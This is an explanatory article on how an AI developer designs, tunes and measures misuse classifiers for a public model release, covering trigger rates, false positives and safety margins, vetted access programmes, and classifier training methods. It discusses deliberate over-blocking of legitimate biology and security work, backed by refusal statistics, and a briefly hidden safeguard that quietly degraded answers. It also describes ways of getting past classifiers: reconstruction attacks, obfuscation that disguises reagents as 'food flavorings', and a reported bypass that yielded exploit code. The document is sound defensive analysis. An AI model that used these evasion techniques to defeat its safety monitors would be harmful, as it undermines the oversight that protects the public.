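# Public release of a capable AI model behind rarely triggered safeguards: how the safeguards are designed and measured

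## The release of Claude Fable 5 and what its trigger rate refers to

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the most capable model the company had made generally available at the time, and its lead was largest on long, complex tasks such as software engineering. Anthropic runs the model with classifiers, which are separate automated systems that detect potential misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, or about most of biology and chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead.

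The arrangement is one response to the problem of dual use, where the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. A model that can find flaws in a program can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. A developer can restrict such a model to people it trusts, or release it widely and try to block dangerous uses. Anthropic did both on the same day, releasing Fable 5 widely and Claude Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

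Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different layers of classifiers around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the pair's tests and safeguards, states that they have "the same underlying model weights", the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Glasswing members got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned the reverse for a small number of biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. It has kept the split since, and the November versions are again a single model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

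Anthropic also wrote in the launch post that the safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions", a session being one continuous period of use, such as a chat or the run of an automated agent. This figure measures how often the safeguards act, which can be a poor guide to how well they work.

### What changed between April and June

Two months earlier, Anthropic had declined to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. The model's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, attributes that decision largely to its hacking skills. In testing, Mythos Preview had autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work only. This was a judgement about one model, and a footnote in the card states that the Responsible Scaling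 Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it.

In a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic also said at the time that it needed safeguards able to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could release such a model to the public. It intended to test them first on a model from its weaker Opus line, where a failure would do less harm.

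By June the underlying model was Mythos 5, which Anthropic reported scored modestly above Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers working on chemical or biological weapons. The case for release therefore rested on the safeguards, which the company now called "robust enough for a general release". Its evidence included more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts to defeat them, none of which produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole blocked category at once. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted at the end of June, Anthropic added that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

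Besides improving its classifiers, Anthropic decided to accept a large number of mistaken blocks. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model as a result. According to the system card, Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could release the model sooner, and left precision for later. The tradeoff is clearest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for every user, including those with no interest in biology.

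The trigger rate at launch was therefore partly a choice. A company could have lowered it by drawing the boundary more tightly, but it would have had to release the model later or let more misuse through.

### The path of one request

For the user, the system works in a few steps, which Anthropic describes in the system card and the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

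1. The user sends a request. Classifiers check it, together with everything else the model reads in order to answer: files, web search results, stored memory, material from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a block.
2. If no classifier fires, Fable 5 answers. Checking continues while the answer is appearing, and a classifier can still cut it off partway.
3. If a classifier fires, Fable 5 gives no answer, or no more of one.
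4. In Anthropic's own apps the system then runs the same request on an Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and shows a notice that the model has switched. This is the fallback. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.

The fourth step is different for software developers, who reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send it requests. By default, a blocked request returns a refusal with a reason code, and it falls back to Opus only if the developer has set that up. Opus has its own safeguards, which may also block the request.

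### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A classifier either flags a request or doesn't, and the request is either harmful or not, so there are four possible outcomes. "Harmful" here and in the table means content that the safeguard is meant to block.

| | Classifier fires | Classifier does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Right block | Miss |
| Harmless request | Wrong block (false positive) | Right pass |

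Three standard error measures follow from the counts in these cells, and the trigger rate can be written in the same terms:

- False positive rate = wrong blocks ÷ (wrong blocks + right passes), the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks.
- Miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + right blocks), the share of harmful requests that get through.
- Precision = right blocks ÷ (right blocks + wrong blocks), the share of firings that hit what they were meant to hit.
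- Trigger rate = (right blocks + wrong blocks) ÷ all requests.

All four can also be computed over sessions. They differ in their denominators. The false positive rate covers only harmless traffic and the miss rate only harmful traffic, so neither depends on how common misuse is, but precision does. If harmful requests are very rare, even a classifier with a small false positive rate will be wrong most of the times it fires, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

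Real requests can be hard to sort into the table's two rows. In biology, Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean that the classifier fired on content outside its scope, and "false negative" to mean that it missed content inside its scope. A request can be in scope without being harmful. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, so a researcher who asks Fable 5 for help with this work may well be making an in-scope request. If so, blocking it counts as correct under Anthropic's definition, even though the researcher has done nothing wrong.

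Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company still counts these blocks as false positives, although they are intended, and they frustrate users just as accidental ones do. A false positive rate therefore depends on how the person counting classifies dual-use work and the safety margin, and a published rate means little without that information.

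### What "less than 5%" leaves open

The launch figure is a trigger rate, the sum of right and wrong blocks over all sessions. Let *h* be the share of sessions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then

trigger rate = *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*.

A single published trigger rate is not enough to determine three unknowns, but it does set an upper limit on wrong blocks. If the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, then wrong blocks also occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. This limit is useful to a customer who wants to know how often the safeguards will interrupt their work.

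The trigger rate is nearly useless as a measure of misuse. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, two systems could each trigger 4,500 times and still catch different numbers of the harmful sessions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right blocks | 95 | 20 |
| Misses | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong blocks | 4,405 | 4,480 |
| Right passes | 95,495 | 95,420 |
| Trigger rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |
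| False positive rate | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 80% |
| Precision | 2.1% | 0.4% |

Systems A and B have identical trigger rates, even though A stops nearly all the misuse and B lets most of it through. When *h* is small, the first term of the formula is close to zero, so the trigger rate is roughly the false positive rate. A safeguard that never fired would have a trigger rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%. The company cannot find the miss rate by counting firings more carefully, because a miss is a harmful request that did not trigger the safeguard. To measure it, someone has to send the system requests already known to be harmful, or search past traffic for misuse that got through.

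Later in the launch post, Anthropic restates the figure, saying its "early data" show that more than 95% of Fable sessions "involve no fallback at all". Those data presumably came from use before the public had the model, since the post appeared on release day. The two statements are not quite equivalent, because a developer who has not configured a fallback can have a request blocked in a session that contains no fallback. Fable 5's training also leads it to decline some dangerous requests itself. Such a refusal involves neither a fallback nor the firing of a classifier, though it may look much the same to the user.

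For about a day, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. On requests about building frontier AI models, it made the model's answers less effective without notifying users or switching models. The original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is too little to noticeably change the 5% figure, but a count of fallbacks would not have included these requests. After developers and researchers reacted angrily, Anthropic announced the day after release that it would replace the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback.

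Then there is the word "average". The classifiers cover particular subjects, so firings cluster among the people who work on those subjects, and the typical experience of a biologist has little to do with that of a novelist. Outside testers ran into this at once. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their reports:

- Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions.
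- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%.
- Vals AI, another tester, found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

These figures are shares of test tasks, chosen to be difficult and often scientific, so they do not contradict a figure of under 5% for sessions in ordinary use. But they show how far one user's rate can be from the average. The effect of refusals also varied widely in Vals AI's tests. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

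Some of the early firings were plainly absurd. The writer of Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after release and got a downgrade to the weaker model. The same question soon afterwards produced a normal answer. Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, and the launch figure belongs to the launch configuration, which lasted three days in public before the model was withdrawn. The main dates since then are these:

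- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: Anthropic suspends both models after the US government, aware of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, imposes export controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns worldwide, with an improved cybersecurity classifier.
- 7 August: Anthropic announces narrower biology safeguards, which cause far fewer fallbacks.
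- 1 September: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

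## Deciding what to block and for whom

How often a safeguard fires depends first on how much the provider chooses to block. A classifier that blocks only recipes for nerve agents will interrupt almost nobody, but if it blocks all of chemistry, it will interrupt students asking for help with their homework. Anthropic tested what Fable 5 could do without safeguards and judged who might use those abilities to cause serious harm. It then had to decide how much of the surrounding subject to block along with the dangerous content.

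### From capability tests to a blocked subject

In chemistry and biology, Anthropic begins with two thresholds from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each describes a kind of attacker and the help that a model would have to give them. Anthropic defines them in the system card roughly as follows:

- CB-1, for known weapons: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and to use it.
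- CB-2, for new weapons: the model can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

Many of the tests ran on a version of the model without its usual refusals, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

Anthropic learned little new from the CB-1 tests. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221, but the older Opus 4.8 had already scored 0.47. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, where Anthropic's threshold for a notable score is 0.80. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade screening by DNA synthesis companies, succeeding for only 2 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 by default, as it had several earlier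 models. CB-1 models need a classifier for a narrow set of weapons-related requests, and Anthropic's recent models already had one.

The evidence on CB-2 led to the wider block. The strongest piece of that evidence was an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a person skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists, yet two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic reads the generalists' result as a sign that the model can cancel out a specialist's advantage. But there were only three teams on each side and all of them had the model, so nobody measured how large the advantage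 would have been without it.

Anthropic also tested its models on adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy, by asking them to predict which altered versions of the virus's outer shell would still assemble. In the launch post, Anthropic stressed that Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models by reasoning alone, and warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. According to the system card, however, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had also beaten the specialised model used as the baseline, so the result looks less distinctive. When the testers supplied potentially misleading training data, the older models got worse but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

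The evidence against CB-2 was also substantial. Expert testers found that Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything they considered new. It also tended to carry out plans even when it had noticed flaws in them. In one trial, five teams used the model to construct scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Chemists reported arithmetic errors and incorrect molecular notation, although they rated the model's help more highly than biologists did. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would have worked.

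Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a new biological weapon and materially raise their chances of success, and that it might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Anthropic therefore blocked most of biology and chemistry on the model, even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. The threshold is based on whether a model can replace an expert, but a model can be dangerous well before that if it makes existing experts faster.

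### The reasons behind the other categories

One reason to block cybersecurity work is that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a flaw. Axios reported that in recent tests Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic said it covered offensive work in general, not just exploit writing, because Mythos-class models can also carry out other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. It also expected determined attempts to get round the safeguards, since many people can make money from cyberattacks.

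Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. Anthropic had previously found large-scale attempts to distil Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries. A large enough collection of answers could help someone build a nearly equal model and release it without safeguards, even if no single answer is dangerous. The distillation classifier therefore has to recognise a pattern of extraction rather than a particular subject, which is what the other classifiers look for.

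The fourth category, frontier AI development, appears in the system card but not in the launch post's list. Anthropic worries that its model could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it remains uncertain how severe this risk is. The classifier for this category targets a few kinds of work, such as building the systems that train very large models and designing the chips that run them. Its first version operated without being visible to users. The safeguard is not based on a capability threshold, and Anthropic judges the model to be well below its own engineers at AI research in the system card.

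Both of these categories also protect Anthropic's commercial position. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and elsewhere in the system card it calls the AI-development measures "competitive use safeguards". The safety argument may still be right, but outsiders have less evidence to check it against than in biology, where Anthropic published test scores.

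### Harmless, dual-use and harmful requests

Requests within a category range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, as Anthropic illustrated for cybersecurity when it redeployed Fable 5. Asking for a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous, because defenders and attackers both need to find them. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked both kinds of request, along with some probably harmless ones as a safety margin.

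A better classifier can separate some of these requests but not all of them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Someone who wants to understand the mechanism to make a medicine and someone who wants a poison could ask a model how to isolate those components in exactly the same words, and the right answer could be the same for both, because the difference lies in what each person does afterwards. The same problem arises when a researcher asks about growing a pathogen for a live vaccine.

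Asking users to explain their purpose won't reliably identify a capable attacker, who will supply a good explanation. Anthropic expects sophisticated actors to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A real scientific career doesn't guarantee that a user's work is safe, either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development.

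A classifier may block a harmless request for two reasons, and each needs a different fix. If it has misread a question about blood tests as a question about pathogens, better training can correct the error. If it has correctly recognised a question about growing a pathogen, the text alone can't show that the request is harmless, and the provider needs to know something about the person asking. When Anthropic narrowed its biology block in August, it stopped blocking many everyday health and education questions but kept the fallback for virology, toxicology and molecular design.

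### What the safety margin buys and costs

A hypothetical set of 10,000 requests about software security shows the exchange that a safety margin involves.

| Band | Requests | Harmful requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 9,000 | 0 |
| Probably harmless (the margin) | 800 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 180 | 18 |
| Clearly harmful | 20 | 20 |

Without a margin, the provider blocks the bottom two bands, which stops 38 of the 42 harmful requests but also blocks 162 harmless ones. Adding the margin stops the last four harmful requests but blocks 796 more harmless ones, or 199 for each extra harmful request stopped. The margin is worth adding if letting one harmful request through does more than 199 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That is easy to believe for help with a pathogen but doubtful for help finding a minor bug in a website. A provider that used one margin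 for both would either block too many harmless requests about bugs or let through too many harmful ones about pathogens.

The table assumes that the classifier sorts every request into the right band, which no real classifier does. The margin also helps catch misclassified requests. If the classifier rates an exploit request as somewhat safer than it is, the request may still fall in the blocked margin. A provider that trusts its classifier less therefore needs a wider margin.

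A wide margin also makes narrow jailbreaks less effective. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, often by making a request look slightly more innocent than it is. If the block begins exactly where harm begins, a small disguise can get an attacker something harmful. With a wide margin, the same disguise gets only something that was probably harmless, and the attacker needs a much stronger technique to reach the dangerous material. The margin does not protect against a universal jailbreak in this way.

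The best-known case is the bypass that led to the suspension in June. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, writing code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, several of them, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. The comparison supports that conclusion, since attackers gained nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic's own illustration places finding vulnerabilities in the ambiguous band, beyond the safety margin, so the case was closer to the dangerous end than the phrase "safety margin" suggests.

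The episode also points to a drawback of wide margins that is separate from their effect on users. The more harmless material a provider blocks, the more ways there are to get past the block without reaching anything dangerous, and each looks like a broken safeguard to an outsider who does not know where the margin ends. In this case, Anthropic responded with a classifier that covered the reported technique and, as a result, flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

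### Withholding, blocking and vetting

A provider with a dangerous and useful model has four main options, and Anthropic has used all of them.

A developer can withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. This completely prevents misuse by the public, but it denies the model to people whose work has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. It also gains only limited time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes the company's forecast that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards.

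A provider can block only a narrow set of requests, as Anthropic did for biology before Fable 5. Few legitimate users notice a narrow block, but the provider has to know in advance which requests are dangerous, and a capable attacker can break a project into steps that each look ordinary. Anthropic wrote at launch that it was no longer certain a narrow block was enough, because it was now concerned about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific tasks.

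Blocking a whole subject removes the need for that foresight. The classifier only has to recognise biology, which is much easier than recognising dangerous biology, so the provider can build it sooner and an attacker has more trouble disguising a request. But the block also applies to everyone who asks about the subject for legitimate reasons.

The remaining option is to vet users, the only option that uses information from outside the request. Vetting takes time and money on both sides, and safety then depends partly on the vetting instead of the classifier. An approved user may lie, lose a password or pass results to someone else, so Anthropic combines vetting with monitoring and still forbids some uses.

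These options work best together. A broad block keeps the capability from the general public, and vetting restores it to the people the block hurts most. As a middle course, a provider can approve a product rather than each person who uses it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into security tools that defenders already have.

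### Trusted access for security work

Anthropic runs two main programmes for vetted users, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Members can use Claude Mythos 5.2 with safeguards suited to their field.

The cybersecurity programme began in the spring and took its present form on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models "block most cyber work", a policy that by then covered the cheaper Opus and Sonnet lines as well as Fable. Anyone can use the public models without approval for everyday secure programming, such as reviewing code, patching known flaws or sorting through security alerts. For work beyond that, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

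| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
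| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The tiers range from defensive to offensive work, and the checks become stricter as the work becomes more offensive. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also has to prove its standing, for example with an industry accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. It must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review.

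Approval relaxes the safeguards without removing them. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), the mass destruction of data, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Cycode, a software security company that joined an earlier version of the programme, says Anthropic similarly separated prohibited work such as writing ransomware, which it would not unblock for anyone, from high-risk work with a clear defensive use. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake. By default, they must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

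The resale rules are meant to prevent unvetted people from gaining access to the model through a vetted customer. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security company needs separate permission to use the model for clients, who may receive the finished work but may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

Some organisations will not qualify however good their security is. According to the October version of the same help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Legitimate defenders in some countries may therefore be unable to join.

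### Trusted access for the life sciences

Biologists had to wait longer for access. At launch Anthropic promised that some researchers could join a programme within weeks. By August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, it was still setting up the programme with the US government and had only begun to enrol participants. Everyone else in biology and chemistry had to use the Opus models. The Life Sciences Verification Program is now open to applications, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted life scientists through it. Members can also use Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards more permissive for biology.

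OpenAI also vets life scientists, and its published conditions show what a provider can check. Applicants to *Trusted access for life sciences* must prove their identity and their affiliation with an organisation, and describe a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The terms in *Trusted access for biology research* limit users to the activities in their approved application, which may include vaccine development, genomics and biosafety research. These conditions tie each user to an institution that can supervise the work and answer for it. They make a request about pathogens less ambiguous, but the provider still can't know what the user intends.

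### The case for and against a broad block at launch

The main argument for Fable 5's broad block is that it let everyone it didn't affect use the model sooner. Anthropic's estimate of the delay it avoided looks realistic, since the narrower biology classifier arrived two months after launch. A block that is too broad is also easier to correct than one that is too narrow, because the provider can loosen it later but cannot take back a dangerous answer once someone has read it.

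The objection is that the burden falls on a small group, often the people who could do the most good with the model. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 partly on its scientific promise, reporting that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster for the company's own experts, but then blocked most biology work on Fable 5, the public model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. In The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users complain of harmless requests that set off the safeguards and of sessions that stopped mid-task. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, writing that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

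In cybersecurity, blocking legitimate work can harm people other than the user. A defender who cannot check whether a flaw is exploitable may take longer to fix it, which leaves people who depend on the software exposed. If Anthropic's forecast about rival models is right, attackers will soon have comparable tools whatever it blocks, so equipping defenders first becomes more urgent. Anthropic did this for the organisations in Glasswing, which had Mythos 5 on launch day, but smaller security teams and independent researchers had no general way to apply for a Mythos model until October.

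The fairness of the broad block therefore depends largely on how quickly vetting followed it. In biology the risk was grave enough to justify a broad block while the classifier improved, but for the first two months most professional biologists could neither get help from the public model nor join a programme that offered it. Vetting also favours people in established institutions. An independent security researcher can get Defense Access but not the tier that allows exploit development, and a biologist without an institution could not meet OpenAI's conditions.

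## Building the classifiers

A provider that has decided what to block needs a classifier that recognises the material however a user words it. Past misuse is a poor source of training examples, because few people ask a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon and those who do may disguise the request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed writing the rules in plain language and having a language model invent the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented versions that need far less compute to run, and Anthropic modelled Fable 5's safeguards on this work. Nearly everyone who wrote the two papers works at Anthropic, so most of the results below are the company's tests of its own safeguards.

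### From written rules to a trained classifier

The method has five steps.

1. Write a constitution, a list of rules describing what to block and what to allow. In a published example about chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes naming common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry.
2. Generate examples. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests in every category and then answers them. A second model filters out any refusals that slip in.
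3. Vary the examples. Language models translate them, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
4. Train the classifier. The team takes an existing language model and continues its training on the labelled examples, mixed with ordinary harmless requests and answers. For the first classifiers, these came from contractors and not from Anthropic's users.
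5. Add attacks. The team gives a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asks it to invent new ones, including attacks spread over many turns of conversation. These join the training data, and the team can repeat the step whenever testers find a new weakness.

The list of harmless categories matters as much as the list of harmful ones. A classifier that has only learned what to block tends to also block harmless requests on related topics, and Sharma and colleagues found that specifying the permitted categories was essential for keeping mistaken refusals down.

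A provider can move the boundary by editing the rules and generating new data. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier over several weeks last summer. It rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the new version triggered about 85% fewer biology fallbacks.

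Real users don't write like the model that invented the training examples, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed false positive rate, larger classifiers generally caught more attacks, and so did classifiers trained on more data or more kinds of variation. But a larger classifier needs more computation for every request, and much of the later work is about avoiding the extra computation.

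### Stopping an answer partway through

The first generation used two classifiers. The input classifier read the request before the model answered. The output classifier read only the answer and revised its estimate after every token (a word or part of a word). If the estimate rose above a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to predict from the opening whether the whole answer will be harmful. The team trained it by giving every partial version of an answer the label of the complete answer. This training doesn't fully match real use, where the system can't undo a decision to stop. A high score at token 50 ends the answer even if the score would have fallen again by token 200, so the decision to stop depends on the highest score so far.

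Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the classifier's estimate at token *t*, the score they trained on was

(1 − *ω*) × *p*<sub>t</sub> + *ω* × (the highest estimate up to token *t*),

where *ω* rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Starting with the highest estimate alone can make training unstable, because only one token in each answer then provides anything to learn from.

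Cutting off an answer also depends on ordinary software working properly. One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged each answer.

### What the first generation blocked, and at what cost

The best-known results in the 2025 paper come from two different systems.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
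| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active human testers | Automated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | Success rate of attacks cut from 86% to under 5% |
| Effect on users | About 44% of traffic refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

For the prototype, the team offered up to $15,000 for a technique that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 submitted reports described a technique that extracted all ten answers. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful technique extracted five.

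That is good evidence about the prototype, but the prototype refused 44% of requests, too many for a commercial product. The later version was practical, but no human testers had tried to break it. As a partial test, the team replayed a sample of the human attacks against several setups. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model trained to refuse harmful requests, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. They succeeded even less often against an improved version. However, the replayed attacks were designed for the prototype, and a real attacker would adapt to whatever system was in place.

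The 0.38% figure comes from 5,000 conversations with Claude, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. With so few, chance alone could easily move it by a tenth of a percentage point or more. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the compute needed for an answer. An ordinary Claude model instructed to act as the classifier used more compute, refused more harmless requests and stopped fewer attacks than these classifiers did.

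The first generation did not stay unbroken. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that one participant in a bounty programme found a universal jailbreak.

### Judging an answer together with its request

Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that it looks like cooking instructions to a classifier that checks only the output.

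Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's score fell from its usual 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. They are not much reassured by these drops, because the difference between them suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce performance less.

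To address this, the team used an exchange classifier, which reads the request along with the answer and checks the answer in batches of tokens. If the request sets up "food flavorings" as a code, the classifier can interpret the answer accordingly. The team didn't need to train it specially because the existing input classifier worked well when it was also given the answer.

Researchers compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. But the classifiers cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to read every answer.

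### Reading the model's internal activations

When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations and normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(**w** · **a**<sub>t</sub> + *b*),

where **a**<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, **w** the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

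Probing takes almost no extra computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Probing all its layers would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Two adjustments made the probe accurate enough to use. The first averages its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't stop an answer. The second deals with conversations that start innocently. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them then turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would learn to give it a probability of about 50%. The authors instead weighted the training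 error at each token by

exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens in the conversation),

where *z*<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score before conversion to a probability. Tokens with low scores then have almost no effect, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, as it should, since one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

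In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. The probe beat a small separate classifier and nearly matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either.

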